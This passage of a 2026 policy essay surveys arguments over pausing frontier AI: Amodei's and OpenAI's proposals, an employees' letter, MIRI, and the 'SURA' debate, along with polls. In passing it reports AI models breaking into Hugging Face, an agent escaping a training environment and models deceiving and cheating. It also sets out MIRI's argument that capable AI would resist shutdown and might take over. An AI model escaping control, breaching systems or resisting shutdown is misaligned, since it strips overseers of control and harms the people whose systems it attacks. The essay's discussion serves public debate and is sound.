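The January essay is harder to reconcile with the September one. In January he objected that nobody could enforce a slowdown, and neither of his reasons for changing his mind answers that objection. Faster progress and a frightening accident make a slowdown more desirable, but they don't make it any easier to hold China to one. He also says he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He compares studying the weak models of the day for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That may well have been his view in 2023, but it isn't the objection he raised in 2025 or in January 2026.

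A slowdown short enough to fit inside the American lead would close part of the gap, because China wouldn't have to agree to it. Amodei seems to have such a slowdown in mind. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argued in November that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. But the United States also had a lead in January, when he explicitly rejected a slowdown confined to the democracies. He probably overstated his case then, and the September essay would have been more convincing if it had admitted this.

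In the November essay, Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely and adds, in brackets, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In 2023 Anthropic meant to allow for the worst until the evidence ruled it out, but under the November wording it would continue until its leaders stopped believing that AI could be built safely. Evan Hubinger admitted in September that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. His admission is compatible with believing that a solution exists, but it shows how far the research is from confirming that belief.

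The promise is also in tension with Anthropic's view of unilateral pauses. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quotes the company as saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. If so, stopping would achieve little in the situation for which Amodei promises it, unless Anthropic's alarm led the other labs to stop too. The promise is still coherent, because a company can refuse to build something lethal whatever its rivals do, but its wording is vague about what would trigger it.

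### Can good choices make the risk small?

Amodei's case for building AI at all depends on the claim that people can make the risks "very small" through the right choices. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that because several companies can build powerful AI, how each of them does it matters a great deal, and that a careful company can improve the others through what he calls a "Race to the Top".

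For example, when somebody accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This is believable, and it answers the complaint that a careful company changes nothing by taking part. But Amodei admits that the approach works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field.

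Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that the risk can become very small. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's best practice falls far short of what superintelligence would require. He also cites Amodei's concession, in a footnote, that a company in second place can still pull the others upwards, though less powerfully. If so, the Race to the Top is a much weaker reason to be first than to be near the front.

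Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with Amodei about how many years are needed to make the risk very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Lifland thinks the work would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, negotiate hard with China, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

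Amodei's plan makes sense if a year or two of alignment research is enough, and Lifland's pause would then sacrifice more for the same result. But if alignment takes ten years, a slowdown that lasts only as long as the American lead would end before the research is finished. Neither man can prove his estimate, but Amodei's is more demanding because he has to be right about both the research and the lead.

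Lifland also uses his model to estimate how much Amodei's proposals would delay AI progress. In November Amodei suggested a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If kept up throughout the period of fastest progress, he estimates, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. The company also put off a pre-training run by six weeks while its other research continued, which Lifland thinks delayed dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

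These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland suspects the last figure is a little low. Even so, they suggest that Anthropic has taken real steps, but that these are tiny compared with the extra "year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

### OpenAI and the employees' letter

Sam Altman has moved in a similar direction. In July 2025 he told Theo Von that someone else would press ahead if OpenAI did not. On 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked to White House officials about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable". Axios also quotes the reason he gave on a podcast, that society may need time to harden itself against each new level of capability. He said the Hugging Face breach was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

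In 2025 Altman gave the rivalry as a reason to hurry, and a year later he treated it as a problem to solve. These answers are consistent, because someone who expects rivals to take over whatever work one company gives up has good reason to want limits on all of them. He didn't say either time that OpenAI would slow down for long on its own.

OpenAI published a fuller answer, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to continue building smarter AI and propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. Constantin (2026) summarises the two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*: the limits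 can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company may pass each threshold only after showing that its safeguards are good enough.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model reads a passage of *n* words and gives the words that come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is the *n*th root of 1/(p₁p₂…pₙ). A model that gives every correct word a one-in-ten chance scores 10, and lower is better. Companies can calculate the score with little computing, which makes it attractive for an agreement. But language models are already much better than people at guessing the next word, so the score can't directly measure how far a system exceeds human ability at anything else.

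Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because the second principle would stop a company at a threshold until it could show adequate safeguards. But without a specific threshold or an inspector, nobody could tell when OpenAI had broken its commitment, so for now the proposal would work almost as Downes describes.

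OpenAI's actions are better evidence than its wording. The company says that in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman use the pause to argue that cautious companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. The pause also weakens the claim that a company can't stop even briefly without losing its competitive position, since OpenAI stopped for a time and remained one of the leaders.

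"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of July 2026, gives a more careful short answer than either chief executive has. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the first day. The employees write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that people may therefore need "the option to buy time".

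The signatories say in a single sentence that nobody stops alone because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to. They then say that everyone doesn't stop together because the world lacks the technical and governance tools to do it. Both statements are consistent with building AI in the meantime, and neither depends on claiming that the signatories' own company is the careful one.

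The employees don't say when anyone should use the tools or what they would do if the government refused to help. Their comments on the letter's website show why they could not have agreed to say more. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the letter makes it widely known that coordination may be needed. He would also like the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved, which would be an obvious way to show they were serious.

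Amodei signed the letter six months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable, which suggests that his view was already shifting before September. According to Axios, OpenAI helped shape the wording. That fits with Altman's talks at the White House, but it also means that a company in the AI race helped decide how much its own employees would ask for.

Many people heard a stronger request than the employees had made. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a story from CNN's wire service, reported that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development, when they had asked for the means to slow it. A careful reader can see the difference, but the employees' text dwells on a loss of control, so the journalists' reading is a natural one, and the signatories should probably have expected it.

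### The campaigners' answers

*The Problem*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that nobody build superintelligence, at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves. MIRI's researchers put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't step in soon.

Their argument starts with how engineers make AI. They grow models by training them, and can't reliably give a model a particular goal or check which goals it has. A highly capable system with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it achieve that goal. Engineers also can't safely learn by trial and error, because the first superintelligence with a real opportunity to take over might do so. Each of these steps is open to dispute, though the first is the hardest to dispute.

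MIRI's best-known short answer is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a September 2025 book by two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The title also answers the objection that "China will build it", because it describes what Katja Grace called a suicide race, which neither a democracy nor a dictatorship can win. In *The Problem*, MIRI compares superintelligence to a global suicide bomb that goes off at an unpredictable time.

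The title overstates MIRI's certainty, since MIRI puts the chance of survival at a few percent. The claim in the essay also covers only superintelligence built with something like today's understanding and methods. A listener who discovers this later may feel misled, although the people who chose the title believe something very close to it.

MIRI wants an effective worldwide ban on building advanced AI, with tight control over the chips and other things needed to build it. Its researchers write that a cautious project may halt voluntarily, but that this does nothing to prevent incautious projects from continuing. In their view, rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough either. This position is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2023 demand to shut everything down, and MIRI has no product whose sales depend on its answer.

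As a first step, MIRI proposes an "off switch". Governments would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settle in advance who can order a shutdown and how. The switch would also be useful in smaller emergencies, such as a swarm of automated accounts spreading false information during an epidemic. The employees of the AI companies asked for something similar a year later, but they want the option of slowing down, while MIRI wants governments to build the switch and use it soon.

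Other campaigners ask for less. PauseAI wants a treaty that pauses the training of the most powerful general systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. ControlAI, which works largely by briefing lawmakers, wants a prohibition on superintelligence. People who fear losing ChatGPT are easier to persuade of a prohibition, but its supporters have to define something that nobody has built. A pause on large training runs affects more of the industry, but inspectors can monitor it in part by counting chips.

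Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar faced the problem of defining what to ban when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason* magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

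Better drafting can answer only part of that objection. Any ban that takes effect before superintelligence exists has to cover some weaker systems, and a few of those may already be on sale. Supporters would do better to say which current systems they are prepared to give up. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. This brings him closer to Amodei, who thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let AI models build their own successors without human understanding.

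### "Pause to do what?"

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks anyone who wants a pause, "Pause to do what?" Amodei says he used to ask the same question. A pause uses up whatever lead the careful companies have and delays treatments for people who are ill now. If researchers learn little during the pause, AI development resumes with the same problem unsolved and less goodwill for a second pause.

The people who want to slow down or stop have given quite different answers.

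| Who | How long | What the time is for |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | An extra year or two | Alignment research on current models, and public debate |
| OpenAI | Until a company has shown adequate safeguards | Proving that people can still monitor and control the next systems |
| The employees' letter | Unstated | Dealing with new risks, security and oversight |
| Lifland | Many years | A deal with China, and high confidence in alignment |
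| MIRI | Possibly several generations | Building a science of alignment that barely exists |

Amodei gives the most direct reply. He argues that today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures in real systems, and he calls the models an almost endless gold mine of insight. He is less convincing about 2023, because even if researchers could have learned little about alignment from that year's models, governments could have used a pause to work out how to verify an agreement. The employees' letter, which he signed, gives the lack of verification tools as a reason why nobody can control the pace of frontier AI development now.

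MIRI has more trouble answering Patel's question. Its researchers doubt that even a well-funded crash programme would succeed, because too few experts could tell a sound proposal from a lethal one. They also think the work may take generations, and that the world is extremely unlikely to have that long. They can answer that surviving in the meantime is a good enough use of the time, which is true for anyone who accepts their 90% estimate. But on their premises a six-month pause would achieve almost nothing by itself, so campaigners who borrow MIRI's arguments shouldn't present a short pause as a solution.

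How long a ban would last also matters to Max Hodak's objection that banning training would require a surveillance state. MIRI in effect answers him with its off switch, which would only require inspectors to watch a limited number of sites. That would be enough for a slowdown of a year or two, but for a ban lasting generations, MIRI would need to explain how inspectors could keep up with better algorithms without watching many more people.

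### Regulatory capture and strategic retreat

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. This is the charge that established companies write rules that only they can afford to follow. Compulsory audits, resident evaluators and waiting periods of two or three months would inconvenience Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. If officials could also block training, a politically connected company might get its rivals' models delayed.

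Amodei has partly answered this. In the June essay he limited compulsory testing to models above a certain amount of computing power, which would spare most small companies, and asked for safeguards against political favouritism. In November, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes and supports, he said that states should generally remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and that obeying the new rules should not protect AI companies from lawsuits, whereas an industry trying to capture its regulator would normally want one weak national law and protection from liability.

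A milder version of the charge still holds, which is that whoever is ahead tends to stay ahead if everyone slows down together. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as reassurance, but a competitor in fifth place would take it to mean that the leaders would keep their lead.

Dave Karpf makes the same point in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. Karpf writes that Amodei is "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". The company went public on 19 November.

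The share sale is weak evidence about sincerity, because someone who honestly believes that a careful company should stay at the frontier also believes that it needs a great deal of money. The sale is stronger evidence of Amodei's priorities, because a newly listed company's shareholders will want growth whenever he next considers a delay.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the officials who work inside banks. Karpf's more practical criticism is that, unlike the evaluators, those officials are backed by the threat of government penalties. Two months later, Amodei proposed that the law require such evaluators and let the government block training as well as releases. This would largely meet the objection if Congress acts.

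Some suspect that companies are presenting a commercially convenient slowdown as caution. The companies reply that they have made sacrifices to be cautious. OpenAI points to its September pause, and Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead many times. Outsiders can't weigh these claims without figures, and Lifland's estimates suggest that Anthropic's latest sacrifices were small. A company could settle much of the argument by committing in advance to a delay long enough for its investors to notice.

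China could also object to Amodei's plan. He wants the United States to seek Chinese cooperation on safety without relaxing export controls, and in June he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips and deny them to adversaries. If the coalition could not win over the remaining repressive governments, it would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" them. A Chinese official could fairly read this as a request that China accept second place permanently and help make the leader safer.

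Amodei can answer that export controls create the lead that makes a slowdown possible, and that the United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Countries have also cooperated on particular dangers while competing on everything else. But if someone tells Americans that pacing will preserve their lead, the Chinese government is likely to hear it too. MIRI avoids this problem by treating superintelligence as a weapon that nobody could use. Lifland proposes pausing first, so that China has some reason to believe the offer is serious.

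## The dispute of late 2026 over whether one company should stop alone

The chief executives' plans for slowing down all depend on other people agreeing to them. On 8 October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026) urged employees who put safety first to resign, which they could do without anyone's agreement. He wrote that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough. He also rejected the arguments that the United States must beat China, or that one American company must beat the others, because he thinks neither the countries nor the companies are ready to build AI safely.

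Bengio did not accuse the people who stay of bad faith. He admitted that he had spent years believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he granted that employees have real reasons to stay, such as far better access to information and resources. He also offered them a place at LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025, which aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio is therefore recruiting as well as warning, but his offer also lets people leave a frontier company without giving up safety research.

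In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that he was moving to METR, an independent group that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck.

Bengio compares the situation to 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan collapsed within a year because, as he tells it, neither side would leave the race first. People who resign do leave first, but that doesn't settle what happens at the companies once the employees who worry most have gone.

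### Alexander's case against SURA

Scott Alexander took up that problem in a post called *Against SURA*. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander defines SURA as the idea that the only ethical course is to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". He divides it into three parts, each about people who are "alignment-pilled", slang for being convinced that alignment is a serious problem.

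- A company that is convinced must stop, even if it expects the others to go on racing.
- An employee who is convinced should quit, even one who works on alignment and thinks their company is morally better than its competitors.
- A country that is convinced should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects other countries to continue.

Alexander sorts the alternatives into two plans. Plan A is to work for a global pause, and Plan C is for what happens without one. In Plan C, as *Contra Scott on SURA* describes it, the careful companies widen their lead, then pause together when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. They put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it at the last possible moment before less careful companies catch up.

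In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander prefers Plan A but doubts that it will happen, so in many of the futures where humanity survives, it survives through Plan C. Plan A needs an alarmed public, informed politicians and technology for checking that everyone has stopped, while Plan C needs frontier companies run and staffed by people who care about alignment. If all those people follow the advice to leave, nobody is left to carry out Plan C. Alexander thinks SURA also makes Plan A less likely.

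A little algebra shows what he and his critics disagree about. Suppose the chance of a global pause is *p*, and humanity's chance of survival is *s* with the pause and *r* without it. A campaign for SURA raises *p* by *x* and lowers *r* by *y*. The overall chance of survival improves if

x(s − r) > (1 − p − x)y.

If p = 10%, s = 90%, r = 60% and the campaign makes a pause five percentage points more likely, the campaign is worthwhile as long as it lowers Plan C's chance of success by less than about 1.8 points. If *r* is only 20%, that limit rises to about 4.1 points. The figures are invented, but they show why SURA appeals more to people who think alignment is nearly hopeless without a pause than it does to Alexander. The result also depends heavily on the signs of *x* and *y*. Alexander believes that the campaign makes a pause less likely (*x* is negative) and harms Plan C (*y* is positive),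 and if so SURA is a mistake whatever the other numbers are.

### How much lead there is to spend

Plan C works only if the careful companies have a lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company is already following a similar plan. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will then pause to use its lead for alignment research. After that it would let AI systems rapidly improve themselves and gamble on a "pivotal act", meaning one decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. This is a guess about motives, and Anthropic describes its aims differently.

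CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed but starts with six points in its defence. It says the strategy is one of very few complete plans anyone has, that commercial success brings influence over policy, and that Anthropic has probably improved its competitors' safety practices. Another point is that people today are not very moral, which might justify Anthropic in gathering power, though few outsiders would find that reassuring. The point about influence is one possible reason to think SURA would hurt Plan A, since a company that stopped might lose its influence in Washington.

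The first objection is that Anthropic has little time to give up. CA23 expects it to have less than a month of lead available. Amodei's own estimates are longer but still short. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

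So a single careful company would have between a few weeks and a few months for crucial alignment research. If all the leading American companies paused together, they might have up to a year. Plan C is therefore promising mainly as a joint pause among careful companies, which Alexander calls his second choice after a global pause. But those companies would have to agree to it when they had the most to gain from cheating, and they have not yet managed to agree in easier conditions.

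### Mowshowitz on the margin

Mowshowitz accepts much of this framework. He says Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause, though the best outcome, probably won't happen, so much of humanity's hope rests on Plan C. He also agrees that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone followed it completely, but the usual decision is whether one more person resigns or one more campaigner tells a company to stop. Mowshowitz expects reasonable versions of this to help Plan C as well as Plan A. For example, a public resignation might lead to safety rules that make the race less reckless even if a global pause never comes. He also points out that the world can prepare for both plans without every person or group working on both.

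He is right about individual choices, but the argument is weaker as a defence of an open letter to the whole profession. A successful letter would persuade many people to leave at once, and they are the people Plan C needs. A company might barely notice one alignment researcher leaving, but it would notice fifty, and it could replace them with people who worry less.

Mowshowitz also says that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm "obviously works". Jacob Coxon's resignation is good evidence that it can. It reached an enormous audience and prompted Benton to explain his own departure sooner than he had planned, and Amodei called for slower progress within the week. But Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind, and earlier resignations had attracted much less attention. Alexander's critics have shown that *x* can be positive, but not that it usually is.

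Part of the disagreement is about whether an alarmed public would help. Grace says some of her allies see the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god" that would be risky to wake. She thinks involving the public is not very dangerous. If she is right, the "raise awareness" half of SURA has few downsides, and people can pursue it without the other half.

### Irving's better version

Irving objects to Alexander's definition of SURA, which includes having "no plan for what happens". Irving thinks the best unilateral pause does have a plan, which is that the company resumes training if its pause does not cause others to pause. He says Alexander admits, deep in the post, to arguing against a weaker version.

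In Irving's version, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stops its frontier training runs and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research. It can define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. It then invites other companies and governments to help adapt and strengthen that definition. Meanwhile, its staff move to alignment and product work.

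Irving's plan answers most of Alexander's worry about Plan C. The careful people stay, more of them work on alignment, and if nobody follows, the company loses only part of its lead. But a rival that expects the pause to end can wait, and the company has to decide what counts as following, which is unclear when a competitor postpones one training run but starts another.

Irving also argues, against Alexander, that a promise to stop if others stop is not necessarily easier to obtain than an actual halt, because it commits the company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, which companies seldom do. The same ambiguity affects Irving's own proposal, but less dangerously. If the evidence is unclear, a company that has only promised to stop will probably never do so, whereas one that has already stopped will at worst restart too soon.

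Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pre-training run partly resembles Irving's plan. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, notes that the company also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. But Amodei presented the delay as following from Anthropic's own standards and did not make its length depend on what rivals did. The delay therefore shows that a leading company can stop part of its work for six weeks, but not whether anyone would follow.

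Alexander had made a similar strawman charge himself. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter proposes that China and the United States both stop training new models, and an opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused. The exasperated supporter would much rather discuss the real difficulties, such as China refusing to sign or secretly cheating. Irving thinks Alexander has now made a similar mistake about unilateral pauses.

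"Strawman" is a little unfair, though, because it suggests a view that nobody holds. Bengio asks employees to leave without first finding out whether anyone else will, and some people believe that building such a machine is wrong whatever others do. Alexander was answering a real position, but he was wrong to treat it as the only kind of unilateral pause worth discussing.

### Buterin, Pace and the analogies

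Buterin attacks Plan C on moral grounds, with what he calls medium confidence. He compares it to the openly jingoistic view of an American technology entrepreneur and says the two are functionally the same, because in both the side that thinks itself good speeds up. He judges plans by a rule he found in Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If every company adopted Plan C, every company would race.

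Plan C differs from simple racing because, by Buterin's own summary, it ends with a pause and a period devoted to safety. Until then, a company following Plan C does much the same thing as one that just wants to win, and outsiders can't easily tell them apart.

Another problem with Buterin's rule, SURA, is that some companies won't follow it. The race would end if every company obeyed, but if only the careful ones do, the careless ones win, which is why Alexander objects. Buterin judges a plan by what would happen if everyone adopted it, while Alexander judges it by what would happen given who is likely to adopt it. Both are reasonable ways to think about ethics, but they give different answers in a race.

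Alexander replied that Buterin had missed his order of preference. In the part of the reply that Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes, he says he wants a mutual pause first and a pause among the most careful companies second. He accepts that the second might fail. What he rejects is the idea that if bargaining fails, the better side should then surrender. He offers four comparisons, none of which he thinks is perfect:

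- He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and would not ask their candidates to drop out so that Republicans win.
- He hates war and would not ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert.
- He wants every country to disarm and would not ask one to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.
- He thinks Twitter is terrible and stays on it, because otherwise bad people would dominate public debate.

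In each of these cases the better side can carry on without causing the disaster everyone fears. A country can keep nuclear weapons as a deterrent for decades and never fire them, but a company that builds a misaligned superintelligence may have caused the catastrophe simply by building it, however good its intentions. The comparisons therefore work only if the careful company's system would be much safer than its rival's.

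Pace offers four comparisons of his own. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, defeat the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them. In another, two countries are stockpiling enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, and the second is doing so to get ahead of the first. In a third, people are dying from an addictive social network while others build an equally deadly competitor, which they plan to fix once everyone has joined.

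Pace's comparisons place the danger correctly, because the well-meaning group is building the deadly thing itself. But the first two change who is deciding. Pace asks what a government should do after it has beaten the worse group, when a race is no longer an excuse. Alexander asks what a member of the second militia should do while the cartels are still arming and no government can stop them. Pace's last comparison comes closest to the real choice. In it, an employee's company has been working on AI safety and now starts to build a doomsday device, on the grounds that its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Most readers will say the employee should quit, though they might hesitate if the company's people were ten times smarter about safety.

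### What they disagree about

| Question | Kind of disagreement | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Does leaving publicly make a global pause more likely? | Fact | Alexander thinks it makes one less likely. Mowshowitz thinks it helps. |
| How much lead could a careful company spend on alignment? | Fact | CA23 expects less than a month for Anthropic. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. |
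| May someone build a machine that could kill everyone to stop a worse builder getting there first? | Ethics | Alexander says yes, as a last resort. Pace would condemn both builders. |
| Should people judge a plan by what would happen if everyone adopted it? | Ethics | Buterin says yes. Alexander looks at what the other side will really do. |
| Does a unilateral pause include a plan for restarting? | What the other side had said | Alexander defines SURA as having none. Irving says the good version has one. |
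| Is Plan C what Alexander wants? | What the other side had said | Buterin stresses his wish to keep it available. Alexander says it comes after two kinds of joint pause. |

More evidence could shrink the factual disagreements. If a company tried Irving's pause, for example, everyone would learn something about whether rivals follow. The ethical disagreements would probably remain whatever the evidence, though not everyone has taken a side. Nate Soares of MIRI, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it is moral to build a threatening technology because one can do it more safely than competitors. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility must do everything in their power to change the circumstances, and he thinks Anthropic falls short. A supporter of Plan C could accept that standard, because it follows from ranking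 a joint pause first.

The disagreements about what people had said were the most avoidable, and the label "SURA" made them worse. Alexander defines SURA as a position with three planks and no fallback. Buterin uses the name more narrowly, for the advice that worried employees should quit and explain their concerns to the media and governments. Decker, who agrees with Alexander, describes SURA's supporters as wanting to "gamble everything" on stopping AI through politics. A person who thinks one company should pause for three months could be for SURA, against it or outside the argument, depending on the definition.

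Mowshowitz's careful restatement of Alexander's position did some good. Before answering, he set out the position in seven claims, aiming to pass an ideological Turing test, which means stating an opponent's view so well that its holders accept it as their own. He found that he agreed with several of the claims, at least in part, and wrote that the practical differences were smaller than they might at first appear. But his headline called Alexander "deeply confused", so people who saw only the headline would have thought the gap was much wider.

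Revising in private brought Herd and cousin_it closer together, but it had worked less well in their earlier debate about making powerful AI obey one person or a few. The method probably helps most when two people already want the same thing and differ over how to get it, which is true of most people arguing about SURA.

### Thirty seconds each

None of the six used these words, but each could honestly give an answer like this in half a minute.

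| Whose position | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bengio | I spent years telling myself the danger was remote, because I loved the work. No company and no country is ready to build this safely, and the safety teams aren't slowing the race enough. There are real reasons to stay. But if safety is what you care about most, leave, and help build AI that people can control somewhere else. |
| Alexander | I want every country to stop together. If that fails, I want the most careful companies to stop together. If that fails too, I'd rather the people who worry about safety were in front, with a little time to spend on it, than have them quit and leave the job to people who don't worry. It could still go badly. |
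| Mowshowitz | If you're helping to build something that might kill everyone, stop, and tell everyone else to stop. You need a very good reason not to. Some decent people think they have one, and we should prepare for a world where no pause happens. But one more person leaving loudly probably helps in that world too. |
| Irving | One company should stop training more powerful models, move those people to safety and products, and ask its rivals to do the same. If they don't, it starts again. It would lose some of its lead, and we'd find out whether the others are willing to slow down. |
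| Buterin | Every company can tell itself that it's the good one and has to get there first. If they all act on that, they all race. I want rules that would still work if my opponents followed them too, so I'm very uncomfortable with a plan that starts with my side speeding up. I could be wrong. |
| Pace | If a rival is building a doomsday device, my company can't make it right to build one by being nicer and slightly more careful. I'd quit, and I'd condemn them both. |

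Alexander's answer is the hardest to give to an impatient interviewer. He needs two sentences about joint pauses before he reaches the point that distinguishes his view, and if he starts with that point, he sounds as though he is defending the race. Irving's answer is the easiest to check afterwards, because whether a company has stopped training is a yes-or-no question. Pace needs the fewest words, but only because the phrase "doomsday device" assumes that the careful company's AI would be about as deadly as its rival's.

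## What voters and lawmakers say: polls, focus groups and briefings

Nearly everyone arguing over SURA already agrees that AI could be catastrophic. A legally binding pause or ban would also need support from voters and lawmakers, most of whom have much less background in the subject.

### Slow down or stop

When polls offer both options, more Americans choose slowing AI down than stopping it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, adults chose among four views on what US AI companies should do. Thirty per cent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported the same preference on 18 September, although most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

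Other pollsters asked different questions and got different majorities. Data for Progress described the Sanders and Casar bill to likely voters and asked whether they supported it, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked about companies building superintelligence. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the results of an AP-NORC poll on the pace of AI development, and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also reports views on pace. Fox News asked voters to weigh caution against competition with China, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025).

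| Pollster and date | Who answered | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | Stop, slow down, or one of two other options | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Whether companies should build superintelligence | 58% oppose |
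| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Pew, February 2026 | US adults | Too quickly, about right, too slowly or not sure | 63%, 19%, 2% and 16% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% and 20% |

The choices on offer explain most of the gap between the 68% who support a bill that includes a pause and the 30% who want to stop. A voter who wants AI to slow down has to say yes or no to the bill, and yes is closer to what that voter wants. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% wanted to either stop or slow down, more than enough to supply the bill's majority. A campaigner who says that two-thirds of voters want a pause is reporting a real result, but many of those voters would probably choose something milder if they could.

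The bill also combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so a single answer can't separate support for one from support for the other. More people backed the bill than opposed companies building superintelligence, which is odd if the ban attracted them. Different definitions of the technology may explain this. Bryson Gillette described superintelligence as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. The bill, as Common Dreams describes it, also concerns programs that can resist attempts to shut them down. If Data for Progress mentioned that to voters, the technology would have sounded worse.

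The Data for Progress poll came out on 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so the interviews must have mostly taken place before his warning. In that poll, 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans already supported the bill.

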